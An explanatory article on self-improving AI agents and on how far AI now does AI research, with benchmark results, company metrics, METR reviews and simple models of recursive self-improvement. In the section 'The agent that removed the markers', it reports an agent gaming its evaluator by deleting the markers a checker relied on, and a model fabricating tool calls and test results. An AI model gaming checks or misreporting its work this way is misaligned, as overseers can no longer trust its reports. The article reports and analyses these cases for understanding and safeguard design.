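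Most of the improvement on SWE-bench did not depend on self-editing. When the original agent made all the edits, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what the system gained from having improved agents do the editing, but it may be too high because the full system had a larger budget. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run of this control about $10,000, so the control could have run for roughly twice as many rounds for the same money. Its gains had already tapered off, though, so the extra rounds might not have helped much.

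Some of the improvement is also luck, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 percent and the starting agent scored 14.2 percent, so the gain fell from 24 percentage points to 16.5.

The agents made sensible changes that a human developer might also have made. Some let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a piece of text instead of the whole file. Others made the agent try a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt, which costs more per task.

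Some of these changes helped other models too. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained only 1.3 points over the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these gains as evidence that the improvements carry over, but each gain amounts to two or three tasks. They acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate harnesses on benchmarks like these.

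### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score imperfectly predicts whether it will produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, published in 2025 by a group that included Schmidhuber, instead evaluates the agent's whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 40 percent of its tasks but its many descendants average 30 percent, while agent B solves 30 percent and its descendants average 45 percent. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to select B because B's descendants score higher on average.

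In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system chooses a clade by Thompson sampling. It uses each clade's numbers of solved and failed tasks to estimate a range of plausible success rates. It then draws a random value from each range and picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it is still picked occasionally. Thompson sampling is common in problems where a program has to divide its effort between options that look good and options it knows little about.

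The group also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this clade measure could simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so in practice the system can only estimate it from the ones it has tested.

An agent can also change its harness during a single task. Live-SWE-agent builds and revises its own tools while it repairs software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in the same line of work.

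### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step in which o1 diagnoses a failure and proposes a change. People wrote that step for coding. The design also depends on the fact that an agent that gets better at repairing software gets better at repairing itself, which wouldn't be true of a skill like writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on work done largely at Meta, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the task, with a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit its own code, so the editing procedure can change from one round to the next. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

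On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed for coding. In one of the other two main tests, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. Neither of these tests involved repairing software. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

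| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. In one of their runs, an agent that accepted 99 percent of papers was right 49 percent of the time, which suggests that a coin flip would score about 0.5. The gain in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than to 70. A human-designed reviewing agent from an earlier project scored 0.630.

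The format problem also weakens the comparison with an unchanging meta agent, whose median score on paper review stayed at zero. The robot task is better evidence that an editable meta agent helps. The starting agent sometimes wrote a working reward function for that task, and the difference between 0.372 and 0.213 is statistically significant. The lead over the version that people had adapted by hand is not significant on either task, but matching that version without the manual work is still useful.

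The meta agents came up with some reasonable working practices, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on what had worked. They noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, and that a later correction had gone too far, with 94 percent of papers accepted. In some runs they also added code that warned when nearly all answers were the same.

These habits helped on a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, prevented further changes to them, and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds the median score was 0.620, compared with 0.0 when the original meta agent did the editing. The starting score of zero was again due to a formatting failure, so the experiment may mostly show that experienced meta agents fix such failures quickly.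 In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, a fresh hyperagent reached 0.610 and an experienced one reached 0.640. That difference is too small to show that the gains compound.

In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, their rules scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

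### AlphaEvolve and Google's infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves whatever program a user gives it. Google has used it on programs that its own AI depends on, but AlphaEvolve does not edit its own harness.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the method. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The user also describes the problem and provides a first program, often a naive one. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions.

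*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including data centre scheduling, hardware circuit design, and kernels for matrix multiplication. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, and matrix multiplication makes up much of the work of training a model.

In the 2025 white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Google reported that the system had found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made a kernel 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve uses, by 1 percent.

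A 23 percent speedup leads to only a 1 percent saving because the kernel accounts for a small part of training. If it takes up a fraction *f* of the training time, the saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*f*

A saving of 1 percent then means that *f* is about 5 percent, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only 5 percent. At Google's scale, 1 percent of a training run is worth a lot of money, but it makes the next Gemini smarter only if Google uses the saved time for more training. Google measured these savings itself, and outsiders can't check them.

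### Coding agents that write their own product

Companies also use their coding agents for ordinary development work on the agents themselves. Anthropic's developers told The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025 that Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company said it was its first model to be instrumental in creating itself. Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

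Claude Code is a harness, so Anthropic's figure describes an AI system writing its own harness. But a share of code doesn't show who chose the features, how many attempts people rejected, how long the same work would have taken without the agent, or whether the agent got better as a result. Much of a product's code handles menus, settings and login screens, which an agent could write without becoming better at programming.

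OpenAI's claim covers more important work, since a bug in training can ruin a model, but OpenAI gave no measurements of how much time the early versions saved or how often their diagnoses were right. "Creating itself" is also a loose description, because earlier versions of the model helped people finish a later one, and debugging a training run is very different from deciding what the model should learn. Neither company described a system that improved itself without people.

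### What stays fixed

| | What the AI changes | Base model | Evaluator | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Fixed | Coding benchmarks | 80 rounds in the main runs |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the editing procedure | Fixed | Task scores that researchers chose | 80 to 200 rounds, with a time limit on each |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | Programs for data centres and training | Fixed during a run | Usually supplied by the user | Set by Google |
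| Claude Code and GPT-5.3-Codex | Product code; parts of the work of training and deployment | New versions when the company decides | Tests and staff | Set by the company |

In the research systems, the base model limits how good the edits can be. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this limit formally. It counts the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as parts that can change, and the model, the code repositories and the benchmark results as outside resources. If those resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the entire self-editing process, so self-editing doesn't extend what is computable in principle. The result doesn't settle the practical question of how much faster or cheaper to run an agent can become.

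The budgets limit the number of rounds but not how often an agent calls the model within a round, and better agents often cost more to run. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from spending more on each task, as it probably did in Anthropic's research system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work compare methods at equal cost. They also found that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator never changed.

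### The agent that removed the markers

Another weakness of a fixed evaluator is that the search keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the agent. An edit can exploit a flaw in the evaluator even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. If one edit in a hundred does so, the chance of at least one such edit over 150 rounds is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent. The resulting agent gets a high score and is more likely to become a parent.

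Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that when its context window held a lot of text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to find an agent that didn't do this.

To detect false tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0, with one point for making no false calls and another for using tools every time the system called the model.

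Agent 96 scored 1.67 by improving the log and deleting false tool calls from the model's output, which solved part of the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. One of those edits removed the markers the checker used to recognise false tool calls, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The checker therefore found no false calls, and the model could go on inventing test results.

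The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. That precaution failed here because the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code. Recording tool calls in software that the agent couldn't edit would have been safer.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues published the edit and called it "objective hacking". They suggested giving future systems a part that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system. Their main experiments had a similar risk, since o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed a failure and could have passed on the answers. The researchers checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The gains on other benchmarks also make it unlikely that memorised answers explain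 the results.

In the hyperagent experiments, agents couldn't edit the evaluator or the task data, and they never saw the final test tasks. The researchers also released their logs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't stop an agent from exploiting flaws in the training score. Held-out tests can reveal this if they don't share the same flaws. Otherwise somebody has to read the code, which is manageable for a few dozen small edits but not for a change the size of the Bun port.

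## How much of the building of AI is now done by AI

To build a better model, a company has to assemble training data, write the training code, run many small experiments before the large one, test the result and decide what to try next. AI now takes part in every stage.

| Stage | What AI does |
|---|---|
| Training data | Writes example problems and solutions, and filters or rewrites text by people |
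| Grading of answers | Scores a model's answers during training, and the scores serve as its reward |
| Code | Writes and edits the programs that train, test and run models |
| Experiments | Starts training runs, watches them and looks for the cause when one crashes |
| Evaluation | Writes test questions, marks the answers and sorts the failures |
| Choice of direction | Suggests ideas and next steps, from which people choose |

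AI does much more of the work at some stages of building AI than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, six phases taken from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

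OpenAI counts tokens, which limits what that result can show about how much of the planning agents do. A decision to abandon an approach takes one sentence, while the code to pursue it may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it.

### Merged code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That figure counts only lines that reached production, while the 90 percent or more that Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited includes scripts and experimental code. Alphabet says AI generates half of all new code at Google. The two companies may count differently, for example when a programmer accepts a suggestion and then edits it, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean much.

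Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that code, the remaining 20 percent would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Engineers who now mostly direct agents are unlikely to be typing more than before, so probably either Claude's true share is higher than 80 percent or much of the remainder isn't handwritten either. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, since it can't trace the origin of every line and other programs generate some code automatically.

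The company calls the eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In the SQLite experiment, Cursor's old harness wrote 6.5 times as many lines as the new one, although both databases passed the same tests.

Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to assess whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible, which would normally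 have taken two to three days. The success rate is harder to interpret than this example because another Claude model judges the sessions and the mix of tasks that people delegate keeps changing.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The benefit is the reduction in errors, not four years of saved salary, because Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job.

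### How much faster people feel

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models at the time, compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought the question through.

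Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment in July 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

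Those were tools from early 2025, and today's agents are far better, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The error in people's estimates is more worrying. The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast but had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no reason to expect the same factor, but the calculation suggests that a gain can be badly exaggerated and still be large.

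In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's summary of a staff survey for counting a missing response as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also objected to an argument that considered only full automation, because AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

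The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with the model Claude Mythos 5. The estimates come from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, considers the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff put little effort into their answers and that a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the company.

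### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic has also tested its models directly on parts of research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

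The two Claude models had the same task, so the comparison between them is fair, and it shows a very large improvement in one year. But the possible speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic points out, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain on a kernel that Google already used is probably a better guide to how much speedup is left in code that experts have tuned.

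In another test, agents had more freedom. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings and tried again. Anthropic measured success by how much of a gap they closed:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between them in about a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

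The agents ran for a total of 800 hours, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. But the agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so giving them ten times as many hours is not unreasonable.

The more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Like the self-editing agents that raised their benchmark scores, these agents were searching for whatever increased a fixed number, and that number did not reward methods that would work on other models. People had also chosen the problem and designed the scoring. The experiment is good evidence that agents can design and run experiments once somebody has defined success, but much weaker evidence that they can produce findings a company could rely on.

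### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested its models' judgement using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51 percent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

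Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50 percent does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The judge also had information that the researcher's path had failed, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

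The two results allow a rough estimate of how the model would do on a mixture. Suppose a fraction *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours like those in the first set, and the rest are good choices like those in the second. If the 20 percent also applies to Mythos Preview, its step would be better in a share of cases equal to

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds one half only if *q* is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 68 percent. Replacing all the researchers' choices with the model's would therefore be an improvement only if the researchers went wrong at more than two decisions in three. The model could still be useful for second opinions, particularly when an investigation is already going badly.

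The rise from 51 to 64 percent is easier to defend. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, and the difference of 13 points, or about 17 moments, is probably not just chance. This suggests that judgement is improving, but from a low starting point.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, a task involves no AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without any human involvement, so it would have to identify the problem, choose an approach, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

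According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1 percent, so nearly all of the rise happened within five months.

A gradual improvement in the model could produce such a steep rise. A task reaches AL4 roughly when AI completes most of it. Suppose a better model raises AI's part in each of a hundred similar tasks from 45 to 55 percent. The share of tasks that AI leads then jumps from 0 to 100 percent, although AI does only ten percentage points more of the work. Real tasks vary, so the effect is smaller, but the index will still exaggerate gradual progress when many tasks are near the threshold.

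The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic's own models produced them from Slack messages and other internal documents. A person who supervises a task still spends time on it, so 26 percent isn't the share of human labour that Anthropic has saved. But Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and if it uses the same method each time, the index should at least show whether AI is taking over more of the work.

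The company also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That number indicates the scale of the activity, but an agent checking a spelling would count the same as one diagnosing a failed training run.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive, so people outside the company can't easily judge whether OpenAI met the goal.

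OpenAI published data on how its research staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than people did. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

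eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent's hours can include failed attempts and time spent by several sub-agents on the same mistake.

The figures on success are more useful. OpenAI had an AI system classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks amount to at most one working day, well short of the "few days" in the definition. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since interns can need some guidance, but it shows how much the claim depends on the words "under human direction".

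In August, OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company had much more computing capacity by then, so agents can't explain all of the increase. Researchers also now post less often in an internal channel where they used to ask other teams for technical help, which is a sign of change that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own speed. One team has stopped holding office hours for such questions. Agents have evidently taken over some of this support work, which used to interrupt both the people asking and the people answering.

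### From more code to finished research

Lines of code, perceived speed and research output can change by different amounts in the same project. Suppose a study takes a researcher ten days: four to write the code, four to wait for experiments to run, and two to plan the work and interpret the results. If an agent cuts the coding to half a day but writes three times as much code as the researcher would have, the study takes 6.5 days.

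| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Speed of writing the code | 8 times |
| Lines of code per day | 4.6 times |
| Finished studies per day | 1.5 times |

These numbers are all correct. A researcher who thinks mainly about coding will report an eightfold gain, while the company gets 50% more studies. Even that smaller gain assumes that nobody needs extra time to review the longer code and that the studies are as good as before.

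The second assumption is doubtful when agents do the whole study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases in which they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

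Two studies are a very small sample, and researchers may be unusually critical of someone else's answer to their own question. The cases are still valuable because people who knew the subject judged the finished work. Both projects would have looked like successes if measured by the amount of code written or the hours agents worked.

Agents that can't do a whole study alone can still help a company move faster. METR assessed the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

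The estimate is based largely on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range is wider, at 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on ordinary work.

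METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, then AI raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is a large effect for a company that was already moving quickly, but it is far below the 12 times that employees reported. The gap would make sense if most of them were thinking of the parts of their work where agents help most.

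Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

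The nonprofit METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company has reasons to describe its product as powerful to customers and as manageable to regulators, so its figures can be biased either way.

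Anthropic's researchers told METR that they made progress mainly with AI's help, and much less through work AI did entirely on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but it concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

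## Whether AI that improves AI speeds itself up

If Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, the pace could stay at that level, as it would after any company adopted a useful tool. But faster progress could produce better tools, which would speed up progress further. Most of the hopes and fears about recursive self-improvement concern the second possibility.

### Three uses of one term

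Recursive self-improvement broadly means AI repeatedly building better AI, but people differ on whether the term requires that humans no longer take part or that the rounds get faster. A July note from METR (2026) lists some of the definitions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the term for any feedback in which a model's abilities help produce better models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, written by Favaro and Clark for Anthropic, uses it for AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement has been under way for years by the first definition but hasn't started by the third.

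In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay the same. This can happen while people are still part of the process. Removing them doesn't guarantee it, because each improvement might be harder to make than the last, and progress would then slow down even in a fully automated laboratory.

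### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

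"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows at most that the machine could design a better machine, and the improvement might be small, take decades, or leave little room for another. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

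Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas today's companies use AI that does part of the research. Applied to them, his argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. More of this work produces better AI.
3. Better AI does more research, or better research.
4. The gain from each round is large enough that the next gain is no smaller.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) points out that much of a researcher's day goes to jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that agents can now handle jobs that long. The usual objection is that the remaining work, such as choosing problems and recognising dead ends, matters most. Anthropic replies that big ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something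 up, see what breaks and fix it.

In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel goes further and compares AI research to mathematics, where he says models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that both fields reward great persistence. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line, while testing a training method on a large model may take an expensive training run. In its reply, Anthropic also counts how often big ideas occur, not how much they contribute. The first premise is probably true of most of the hours spent on AI research, but much less certain for the decisions that guide them.

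The second premise has larger consequences if a company can copy its researchers. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. With AI of the same quality, a company could run thousands or millions. However, they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs.

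The benefit of running more copies of an AI may also grow more slowly than the number of copies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that parallel agents get through many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly.

Better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. They alone have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700. But these gains may depend on scale, because some research finds that algorithms improve faster on large training runs than on small ones. If so, progress would slow when growth in computing power slowed.

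The third premise can fail if AI gets better at the wrong things. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so AI may master speeding up programs long before it can design a better model architecture, which is expensive to test. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper lowers the total cost to 55 percent of the original, and making it free lowers it to 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because it ends unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

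Training data poses a similar problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can write mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers can be verified, and that the chess program AlphaZero taught itself the game in four hours. Work such as managing a factory or treating a patient can't be checked so quickly. AI research could therefore speed up while progress on most other work does not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible, but add that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with everything.

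The fourth premise conflicts with experience in other industries. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research, because ideas get harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the same pattern in AI, where each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. But AI, unlike a better seed or chip, can also do the extra research. Progress can then speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided the amount of research grows fast enough.

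### A simple feedback model

Suppose people and new chips improve a company's models by 10 points a year on some index of ability. AI adds to this in proportion to the previous year's progress:

pace this year = 10 + *r* × pace last year

Here *r* measures how much extra progress each point of progress produces the next year. If the company starts at 10 points a year, its pace depends on *r* as follows.

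| *r* | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Stays at 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | Levels off at 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Rises by 10 every year |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Rises by more every year |

With *r* = 0, growth is steady. With *r* = 0.5, the company speeds up once, then grows steadily at twice the old pace. Whenever *r* is below 1, the pace levels off at 10 / (1 − *r*) points a year, which can still be very high. With *r* = 0.9, it is 100 points a year, ten times the original pace.

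Whether the loop sustains itself depends on *r*. If people and new chips contribute nothing after year 5, the pace halves every year with *r* = 0.5, stays at 50 with *r* = 1, and keeps rising with *r* = 1.2.

Steady growth is not an explosion, even if it is exponential. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account with 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but does not suddenly make its owner rich.

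*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more detailed model with a similar threshold. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. According to the paper, a system can pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and rapid progress can also happen below the threshold. The cases in the table are hard to tell apart early on. In year 2 the pace is 1.5, 2 or 2.2 times the original, and all three fall within METR's range for Anthropic, which is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

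### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines in 1967. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days become 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never run more than five times as fast.

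In AI research, the other 20 days might be spent deciding what to try next, reviewing the results, and waiting for chips and for large training runs, which take a long time no matter who wrote the code. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

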